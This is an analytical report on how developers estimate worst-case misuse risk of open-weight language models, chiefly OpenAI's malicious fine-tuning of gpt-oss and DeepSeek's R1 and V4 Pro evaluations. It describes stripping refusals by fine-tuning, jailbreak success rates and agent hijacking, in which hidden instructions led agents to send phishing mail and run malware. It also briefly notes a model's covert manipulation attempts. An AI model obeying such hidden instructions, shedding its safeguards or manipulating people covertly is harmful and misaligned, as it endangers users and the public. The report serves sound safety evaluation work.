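- The virology test asks how to solve problems in experiments. Since gpt-oss cannot process images, OpenAI used the 101 questions that do not need them.
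- World-class Biology has 70 open questions on expertise that few specialists possess.

On average, the tuned model scored about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people question it. It judged the tuned model generally better than an untuned R1-0528 but less reliable and thorough than o3. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out too late.

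These results give less support to the claim that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, because the average difference on the four tests was small. They also suggest that gpt-oss would have been a modest advance for open models if OpenAI had released it before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The comparison with o3 was better suited to placing gpt-oss relative to OpenAI's High threshold than to measuring what it adds to hosted models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so o3 could show roughly where the threshold lay. Wallace and colleagues also used the refusal-free o3 to represent the most an attacker could get from a hosted model, for instance by breaking a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. That is a high estimate of what people can already obtain. SecureBio later found that two hosted models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in its pathogen and molecular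 biology tests. A tuned gpt-oss refuses almost nothing, so it could match o3's scores and still add to what hosted models offer.

### Why untuned rivals make gpt-oss look worse

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks but did not do the same to the other open models. An attacker could. The comparison that matters for marginal risk is between what an attacker could get from gpt-oss and what the same attacker could get from a rival after the same effort:

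measured lead = tuned gpt-oss − untuned rival

fair lead = tuned gpt-oss − tuned rival = measured lead − gain from tuning the rival

If tuning improves the rival, the measured lead is larger than it would be with both models tuned. On ProtocolQA, for example, the tuned gpt-oss led the untuned R1-0528 by 4.4 points. If tuning raised R1-0528's score by 3 points (an invented figure), the lead would shrink to 1.4 points. Wallace and colleagues likewise wrote that they were underestimating the rivals' worst-case capabilities.

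OpenAI gave the rival models some help. On Gryphon Free Response, it used prompts that got around their refusals, so refusals did not lower those scores. To estimate how much web browsing might help R1, it also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product reportedly built on an R1 model. The rivals mainly lacked further training in biology and in using a browser. That training might have helped them only modestly, since most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

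OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with its rivals before malicious fine-tuning (MFT) and without browsing, which is closer to a like-for-like test. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. TroubleshootingBench was again an exception.

Leaving rivals untuned therefore biases the comparison against gpt-oss, which makes the finding of small marginal risk somewhat more credible. It doesn't affect whether gpt-oss itself could reach High. If tuning would have improved the rivals, the open models already in circulation were also more dangerous than their scores suggest. Test scores also leave out some things that matter to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easily people can run or fine-tune a model and how often it makes things up. A model that fits on one graphics processor could add to the risk even if a rival answers the test questions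 equally well.

### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had already tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about biology. It used filters developed for GPT-4o to remove harmful material, especially on biosecurity, from the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. It also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

To see if halving the biology data had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that scored about the same on general science and mathematics. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology because OpenAI had not halved its biology data. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training data they had used for gpt-oss, then tested both models and found that they performed about equally well in biology.

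One explanation is that a large training set repeats most facts many times, in textbooks, papers and websites, so halving some of the biology data would still leave the model plenty of chances to learn them. Wallace and colleagues found the result partly reassuring, because if the missing half made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology texts.

The experiment cannot reliably show this, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data. It also concerns only the halved datasets, not the hazardous documents that the filters removed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that restoring those documents could raise the model's capability more than their fine-tuning had. So the result shows that halving was a weak safeguard, but not how well a more thorough removal of dangerous knowledge would work.

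### Hacking exercises and simulated networks

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges like those Meta had given Llama 3. It trained the model on 264 challenges that were at high-school or college level or had no assigned level. It saved the professional-level challenges for the final test, so that the model could not score well just by remembering solutions. The model passed a challenge if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

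The training hardly helped. On the professional challenges, the tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the tuned model still scored 3 percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues thought this was because the methods that had improved the biology scores were of little use here. The original model had never refused a challenge, so removing refusals made no difference. The tuned model did not try to browse the web in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. The researchers tried several other ways to improve its results, but none added more than four points.

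OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model must plan and carry out an attack in several steps. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty, and all were simpler than a real company's systems. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even then.

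Wallace and colleagues did not test people on these exercises, but expected a security professional to solve all the ranges and most of the challenges. They argued that a poor score is strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to attack systems on its own. A poor score is weaker evidence about how much the model would help a skilled attacker who uses it for one difficult step and does the rest by hand. Wallace and colleagues considered such help less important because they thought catastrophic harm would require attackers to automate their operations.

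Attackers can also retry. To estimate how much this might help, the researchers fitted this formula to their results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how similar the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and each retry adds less. Suppose p is 10%. With independent attempts, the model would need 14 tries to reach 75%. With α at 0.5 it would need about 174. (These values are only an illustration.)

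Using values fitted to their own data, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. This is an extrapolation, and the formula assumes that every challenge can be solved with enough retries. They thought that so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on its own computers. Publishing the weights makes such a search easier because no provider can limit the attempts or notice the pattern. Retrying would still cost money, but it could make the model more useful to such a group than its scores suggest.

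### The argument for release

Wallace and colleagues did not present their study as a final judgement on the risk of gpt-oss, which OpenAI makes by also considering threat models, safeguards and other evidence. But together, the study and the model card support roughly the following argument. The label after each step shows the kind of risk it concerns.

1. As released, gpt-oss-120b is below High in all three categories. (Absolute)
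2. Attackers who would depend on gpt-oss-120b have no more skill or money than the simulated attacker. (Absolute)
3. OpenAI's fine-tuning brought out about as much dangerous capability as such an attacker could. (Absolute)
4. After this fine-tuning, the model was no more capable than o3 overall in biology, and less capable in cybersecurity. (Absolute)
5. o3 is below High, and so is any model that does no better than o3 on these tests. (Absolute)
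6. Therefore an attacker could not bring gpt-oss-120b to High. (Absolute, from steps 2 to 5)
7. On most biology tests, some existing open model already scores at or near gpt-oss-120b. (Marginal)
8. The other open models would probably score higher if someone tuned them too. (Marginal)
9. Therefore the release adds little to what open models can do in biology. (Marginal, from steps 7 and 8)
10. It is acceptable to publish a model that attackers cannot bring to High and that adds little to what open models can do. (Both)
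11. Therefore it is acceptable to publish gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI's conclusion that the tuned gpt-oss was below High depends heavily on step 5, the comparison with o3. Scores below the expert baselines could not support that conclusion by themselves, because ChatGPT Agent also scored below the median scientist on ProtocolQA and below 80% on Tacit Knowledge, and OpenAI still treated it as High. The two decisions are consistent only because ChatGPT Agent had done better than o3 on several biology tests, while the tuned gpt-oss had not.

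But if o3 was only just below High, matching it left little room for error. METR (2025), which tests AI models and reviewed the fine-tuning method, described o3 as close to the threshold. It noted that o3 had passed an expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, and that OpenAI had not published its exact criteria for High. The tuned model's clear deficit in troubleshooting is therefore the best evidence for step 5, but that deficit would have to last as long as people use the model, even when they have better methods than OpenAI had in 2025. Whether a developer can find the worst case by fine-tuning a model itself is a separate problem, which affects step 3 most directly.

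The marginal part of the argument is weaker than the absolute part, but OpenAI relied on it less. OpenAI had already judged gpt-oss to be below High, and it used the comparison with other open models as an extra check. If gpt-oss had reached High, steps 7 to 9 could still have been true, because another open model might have been just as dangerous. A developer who relied on those steps alone could justify publishing a very capable model because someone else had already published one.

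The marginal-risk argument also covers only biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 but not with other open models, so the case for release there depends entirely on the model being below the High capability threshold.

Step 10 is a value judgement that no test could establish. A model can be below High and still help some people do harm, and Wallace and colleagues accepted that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. Someone who thinks the benefits of open weights justify that addition would accept OpenAI's argument, but someone who thinks even a slightly higher chance of a pandemic is too much could accept every test result and still reject the release.

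*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* stated in its August 2025 abstract that its results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. In the abstract of the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, the authors instead wrote that they believed "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The later wording makes the marginal claim more prominent, although the evidence for the absolute claim was stronger.

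Wallace and colleagues did not expect the argument to work indefinitely. They thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from tuning a model for particular tasks. They also warned that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open-weight releases could gradually push capabilities to High or Critical without a clear jump in any one release.

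## Whether a fine-tuning test can show the worst case

OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss requires that its malicious fine-tuning (MFT) brought out about as much danger as any attacker could. But a score after fine-tuning shows only that the model can do at least that well. Somebody else might train it better. Suppose s(m) is the model's score on a dangerous task after someone has modified it by method m. Then

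measured result = highest s(m) among the methods the developer tried

worst case = highest s(m) among the methods attackers will use

A fine-tuning test's result is an upper bound on the worst case only if the developer did at least as well as every attacker will. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI wrote that it had designed the biology tests to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but that the model's hacking scores "likely represent lower bounds" because better elicitation could raise them. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what an attacker could get from the weights. Simulated tampering does give a better estimate than ordinary testing, but the estimate can still be too low.

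For OpenAI's result to work as an upper bound on misuse, five things have to be true:

- OpenAI got as much out of the model as any attacker would.
- The attacker it imagined is at least as capable as the people who will really modify the model.
- A model that does badly on the tests could not help much with a real attack.
- OpenAI decided which scores would count as dangerous before it saw the results.
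- Nobody later finds a much better way to improve the model.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. They received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and could question its authors for an hour. The draft covered early experiments on o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after the reviewers commented.

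METR published its own account in October 2025. OpenAI had asked for recommendations on elicitation and additional tests that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or say whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to let OpenAI review and approve the account. METR said this had not changed its conclusions. But at OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft from its discussion of OpenAI's criteria for High.

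METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight as implemented, and the ninth may be one that it classed as only partly addressed. It had marked six of the 17 as urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and retested all the models |
| Train the model on data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
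| Show how scores change with more attempts | Published plots |
| Say what skills, data and computing power the attacker has | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from real failures | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for High and justify them | Did not publish the criteria |

The review therefore improved the experiments, especially the elicitation, but it could not establish that OpenAI had found the worst case.

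### Whether OpenAI got the most out of the model

OpenAI had better training tools and data than most attackers would have, and tried more than one approach. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and separately had it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of the extra methods added more than four percentage points. In biology, asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer did not help.

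These results suggest that OpenAI had got nearly all it could from its own approach, but Wallace and colleagues concede that other approaches might have worked better. Their training sets were small and left out important skills. For example, the hacking exercises included plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model used simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by dividing a task among several AI agents. OpenAI also did no further pretraining, which could matter because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

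The four-point figure does not resolve these concerns, because the extra methods used much the same exercises and basic tools and did not give the model a large body of new knowledge. Some scores also had confidence intervals several points wide, so the experiments could have missed a small real improvement.

Casper and colleagues point out that even an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and settings, and that testing every combination would take too much computing power. Researchers do not yet know which combinations they can safely skip. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), assessing the worst case for open weights requires malicious fine-tuning, but it remains unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

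### What later fine-tuning has achieved

No outside group appears to have repeated OpenAI's tests on a fine-tuned gpt-oss, so there is no direct evidence that OpenAI's estimate was too low. But results for other models give some reason to doubt the estimate.

*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W et al., 2026) reported in September 2026 that a seven-person team had raised the capture-the-flag scores of three open Qwen models by about 10 points on average. The largest is about the size of gpt-oss-120b. The result is only loosely comparable to OpenAI's four points because the models and exercises were different. The Qwen models may also have had more room to improve, since OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on multi-step tasks. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that small teams cannot do much better than OpenAI did.

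There is also some evidence that further pretraining helps. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) lists a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on cybersecurity tasks after further pretraining on security texts. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the scores of a model of the same size by about 6 to 10 points on three security reasoning tests. But these models are small and were built from 2024 models, so gpt-oss might gain much less from the same training.

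*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Removing the models' safeguards substantially increased their dangerous capabilities, and the increase was greater in larger models. This supports OpenAI's decision to test an altered version of its larger model, and it means that a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence that a bigger one is safe.

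### Who might modify the model

OpenAI's imagined attacker had technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget. This left out cases such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes its own version for others to use. The start-up would not need bad intentions. Wallace and colleagues themselves note that training a model for ordinary science can give it dangerous skills as a by-product.

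This gap matters because the person who improves a model and the person who misuses it can be different people. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, which can rework the whole model and the software around it
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing power are comparable to a model developer's

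A company could spend more than the attacker in OpenAI's test, use private laboratory data and recover the cost from customers. An attacker who then downloaded the company's version would pay nothing for the improvement.

OpenAI could reply that such a company might just as easily start from a Qwen or DeepSeek model. But that would be an argument about marginal risk, and it would not show that gpt-oss stays below High after a company has retrained it.

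Other developers are often vaguer about the attackers they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of 12 developers. The AI company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who works for three months and spends $1 million on computing. Others wrote only of "terrorists" or low-skilled actors. Zhang found that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major developers of open-weight models, had largely not made public what attackers they assume.

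Zhang argues that nobody can check whether a test is realistic unless the developer says what kind of attacker it is meant to represent. He wants developers to specify six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI was fairly clear about skill, infrastructure and money, but did not give a team size or a time limit. Time affects how many attempts an attacker can make. OpenAI scored each hacking challenge on 12 attempts, but a patient attacker might make several hundred.

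### Why ProtocolQA mattered so much

METR concentrated on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can fix errors in published laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not passed an expert baseline. If o3 had passed it too, OpenAI would have found it hard to explain why it had not rated o3 High.

The tuned gpt-oss was in a similar position. It far exceeded the experts on long written answers, and OpenAI reported that every model it tested beat the average expert at troubleshooting virology experiments. On Tacit Knowledge, the tuned model scored above the 80th-percentile expert's 63% but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. It fell clearly short of the experts only on ProtocolQA and on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI had added in response to the reviewers.

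One reviewer thought OpenAI should drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it was an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting. OpenAI refused, writing that the test provided "a unique safety signal". Without ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench would have been the only biology test on which gpt-oss was clearly below expert level.

The choice of criteria could therefore decide the outcome. Imagine a rule that a model is High if it beats the experts on most of the five tests. With the 63% baseline for Tacit Knowledge, the tuned gpt-oss would pass three and count as High. With the 80% baseline it would pass two and stay below. If the rule required a pass on all five, it would stay below High either way. (These rules are invented, because OpenAI has not published its own.)

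Preregistration means writing down how one will interpret a result before running the test, so that nobody can choose a convenient rule afterwards. OpenAI first told METR that it judged models through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they were or confirm that OpenAI had set them beforehand.

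Judgement can be useful because tests can turn out to have flaws, as ProtocolQA did. Under a rigid rule, developers would have had to use the inflated scores anyway. METR proposed a compromise in which developers update their thresholds regularly but share each version with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins.

Even with a published threshold, it would be unclear how well the tests track real harm. OpenAI's tests do not measure whether a novice with the model gets further than one without it. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial that did, using several leading models, including o3. Novices who used the models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who had only internet search. The trial did not isolate o3's contribution or involve laboratory work. But it suggests that a model can be below High and still help novices a great deal on written tasks,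 so showing that gpt-oss is no better than o3 provides only limited reassurance.

### How long the result stays valid

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods of mid-2025, but attackers can use whatever methods exist when they download it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again after any material change in training methods, tools or the abilities of AI agents. This works well before a model is released, but afterwards developers can do little about a worrying result except warn governments and defenders.

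Progress in other models can also make an old one more useful to attackers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning could close about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model, and that the gains were larger when the frontier model was stronger. The published weights of gpt-oss will not change, but people may be able to make more capable models from them as hosted models improve.

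### Whether other developers have followed OpenAI

Casper and colleagues wrote in a March 2026 paper that, as far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Meta has since promised to train its models on dangerous subjects before publishing their weights, but it reported no results from such training when it announced Muse Spark Open.

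Several developers have offered other evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports tests without safety filters, and DeepSeek has also tested a model without its guardrails. Such tests show how the weights behave as released, but not what an attacker could add through training. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model with gpt-oss-120b and other open models on questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. The coding model did worse than all of them in biology, which is evidence about marginal risk.

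Reflection AI, an American company, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The report defines Limited as no material shift in the balance between attack and defence, and no material growth in threats compared with similar open-weight models. For biological weapons, Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 such models, including gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The second part of the definition depends on what others have already published, so the level of threat it allows rises as open models improve.

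Cost may explain some of the reluctance, since a serious test needs specialised data, computing power and people skilled at training models. Developers also have less incentive to test because finding a dangerous capability would make a release harder to justify than if they had never looked. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the Chinese developer Z.AI, nevertheless call adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before publishing weights.

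### How much a developer can claim

A fine-tuning test is much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to reach High, it would have known the danger was real. Its failure to do so is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because someone else might succeed. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

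OpenAI's result supports a narrower claim, though one far more informative than a refusal rate. In mid-2025, a skilled team with better training tools than almost any attacker could not bring gpt-oss-120b up to expert level at fixing laboratory procedures, and could barely improve its hacking. A novice or a small criminal group therefore probably could not have done better at the time.

How long the claim holds depends on the margin, meaning the distance between the tuned model's score and the level that would cause concern. Suppose that someone finds a way to add 10 points to the tuned model's troubleshooting scores, about the average gain that Li and colleagues reported in a different field. The scores, in per cent, would be:

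| Test | Tuned gpt-oss in 2025 | With 10 more points | o3 | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 28.2 | 38.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 25.7 | 35.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The model would still score below the experts on both tests, but only slightly below on TroubleshootingBench. It would overtake o3 on that test and nearly match it on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's main evidence that gpt-oss was below High was that it was weaker than o3 at troubleshooting, so a gain of this size would remove most of the support for that claim. A developer that wants to rely on such a test for years would have to state beforehand how large a margin it needs, and allow for better methods than its own.

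## DeepSeek's releases and what outside testers found

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, seven months before OpenAI released gpt-oss and compared it with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the release, gives the model's scores on 20 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing. R1 was about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1, a hosted model. None of the benchmarks tested whether R1 could help someone make a weapon or would refuse to.

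In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek rewarded the model for harmless output and checked its reasoning as well as its final answers. DeepSeek reported that, as a side effect, R1 refused some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge and scored 63.7%, when it could have scored over 70%. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, which it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers generated with R1, but it did not put them through that last stage of training. The limitations it listed for R1 were practical, such as mixing languages and responding slowly, according to a summary by the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre.

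R1 therefore came with trained refusals but no argument that publishing it was safe. At the time, it would have been hard to argue that R1 added little risk beyond that of other open models. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, while QwQ-32B-Preview, the open reasoning model DeepSeek used for comparison, solved 50%. Skill at mathematics is not dangerous in itself, but with such a lead in reasoning, DeepSeek would have needed evidence that R1 had no similar lead on harmful tasks.

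DeepSeek did not claim to have removed dangerous knowledge either. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's description of its training data filters, which target hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement. The description does not mention hazardous biology or chemistry.

Fortune (2025) reported at the start of February that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested R1's refusals with 50 jailbreak prompts, and that all 50 worked.

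### The safety evaluation in Nature

In September 2025, DeepSeek published a new account of R1 in the journal Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). The company acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that its better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that people could fine-tune a public model and weaken its protections. This time DeepSeek included a safety evaluation, but it came too late to inform the release, since some of the scores were collected in April, three months after the company published the weights.

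DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the guardrail on its own service. The guardrail flags conversations that contain certain keywords and has another model, DeepSeek-V3, decide whether to retract the answer. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without it. The main results, in per cent, were:

| Test | R1 alone | R1 with guardrail | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six public benchmarks: average safety score | 85.9 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 94.6 |
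| Questions in 50 languages: safety score | 74.2 | 85.9 | 75.2 | 88.3 |
| 1,120 direct questions: unsafe answers | 25.2 | 8.5 | 22.0 | 10.7 |
| The same kind of questions with jailbreaks: unsafe answers | 85.9 | 4.3 | 30.4 | 26.2 |

Guo and colleagues concluded that R1's built-in safety was moderate, comparable with GPT-4o's, and that the guardrail raised it to a superior standard. The first claim is fair for direct questions, but under jailbreaks R1 without the guardrail gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. R1 alone is the right thing to measure when judging the release, although the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because the scores for other companies' models include whatever guardrails those companies run.

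DeepSeek's commentary sometimes describes only the hosted version. For example, DeepSeek wrote that R1 did exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions with the hosted version's guardrail and to 28.9% without it, which was the worst result among the six models compared.

The whole drop in the average benchmark score came from HarmBench, on which R1's safety score fell from 89.3% with the guardrail to 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributed R1's low score to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. That may explain part of it, but not the jailbreak results, because most of the jailbreak questions were about other subjects, including crime, discrimination and physical harm.

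R1 and DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base model, but R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbreak questions, compared with 36.4% for V3. The difference must come from DeepSeek's later training, which made R1 better at reasoning but also much easier to jailbreak than V3.

DeepSeek recommended that other companies add a similar guardrail when they offer R1 to the public. This advice is useful to companies that want a safe product, but someone who downloads R1 to misuse it will ignore it. The evaluation measured only whether R1 would answer harmful questions, not how much the answers would help an attacker. DeepSeek also did not fine-tune the model to test its own warning about fine-tuning.

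### Tests by a rival government

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak. The American reference models complied with 8%.

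CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Hijacking is a serious problem for a business that uses the model, but it has little to do with whether a malicious user could get help with a weapon.

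The US government has an interest in how such comparisons turn out. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". This is a reason for caution about findings that depend on CAISI's choice of models and benchmarks, such as its claim that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones.

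The jailbreak result is easier to trust because, about two weeks earlier, DeepSeek itself had reported a rate of 86% for R1 without its guardrail, using different questions and jailbreaks.

CAISI also found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than V3.1. Lutnick took DeepSeek's lag as proof that American AI dominates. The lag would also support a marginal-risk argument for DeepSeek's release, because a weaker model adds less to what attackers can already do. But the argument would still have to account for the stronger models being mostly hosted, with safeguards that an attacker would have to get past.

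### V4 Pro

DeepSeek released a preview of its next flagship model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. The limitations DeepSeek named were again technical. *DeepSeek V4*, an unsigned online summary of the model's technical report, lists an architecture that DeepSeek called "relatively complex" and difficulty keeping training stable.

CAISI evaluated the preview and published its results on 1 May. It treated models like students sitting an exam, estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

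p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. These are some of the results, with benchmark scores in per cent:

| | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking exercises | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science problems) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
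| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Overall rating | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

On this scale, if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5 and therefore roughly eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own benchmarks had put V4 Pro level with models only about two months old. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and included some that were not public. It also published results that favoured DeepSeek, reporting that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

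The eight-month figure is an average. V4 Pro was much closer to the American models in science than in hacking, and the two skills bear on different dangers. A developer who cited only the average would understate how close the model was to the frontier in science, although general science questions are only a rough guide to whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

The comparison with GPT-5 also gives limited reassurance, because OpenAI had treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology as a precaution and released it behind filters and monitoring. If V4 Pro was about as capable, DeepSeek had published the weights of a model that OpenAI would probably have kept behind safeguards until it had better evidence. CAISI's evaluation does not show that V4 Pro reached High, but an inability argument would have needed direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

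CAISI did not test V4 Pro's safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published in May 2026 by the US research group FAR.AI, found that the model refused every direct harmful request. However, attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

Better resistance to jailbreaks would help mainly with hosted versions. CAISI later evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and found signs of stronger resistance than in other Chinese open-weight models. It added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

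On 13 August 2026 DeepSeek replaced the preview with an official version, V4 Pro 0813. The news article *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* reported that the company briefly advertised "significantly improved agentic capabilities" on its website, then removed the note. Agentic capabilities are a model's skills at carrying out long tasks with tools, and an attacker needs the same skills to automate hacking. The April results therefore could not show that the new version was safe to publish. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a page for software developers, lists the licence as MIT, which places no restrictions on how people use the model.

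### Concordia AI's assessment

In late November DeepSeek got something closer to a full safety assessment, which it had commissioned from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compares V4 Pro 0813 with the April preview, two other Chinese open-weight models (Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3) and OpenAI's hosted GPT 5.6 Sol.

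DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee that they agreed in advance and that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI therefore had more freedom than METR had when it reviewed the gpt-oss experiments, because OpenAI had to approve METR's account. The hope of more work from a client can still put pressure on a consultancy, though less than a veto would.

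Concordia AI based its conclusions on black-box testing, meaning that it sent requests to the model through an API (a software interface) and saw only the responses. METR had better information, including details of the training data.

Its main finding was that V4 Pro 0813 had weaker dangerous capabilities than both the best open-weight models and the best hosted models in all five areas.

| Area | What Concordia AI found |
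|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model can help users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | It beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may make laboratory troubleshooting and the interpretation of DNA and protein sequences easier for people who lack the knowledge |
| Chemical risks | It knows a lot of chemistry, but other models did better on difficult reasoning and on hazardous compounds |
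| Harmful manipulation | Its attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot than the preview's. It avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often than the preview did, but less often than the other models |
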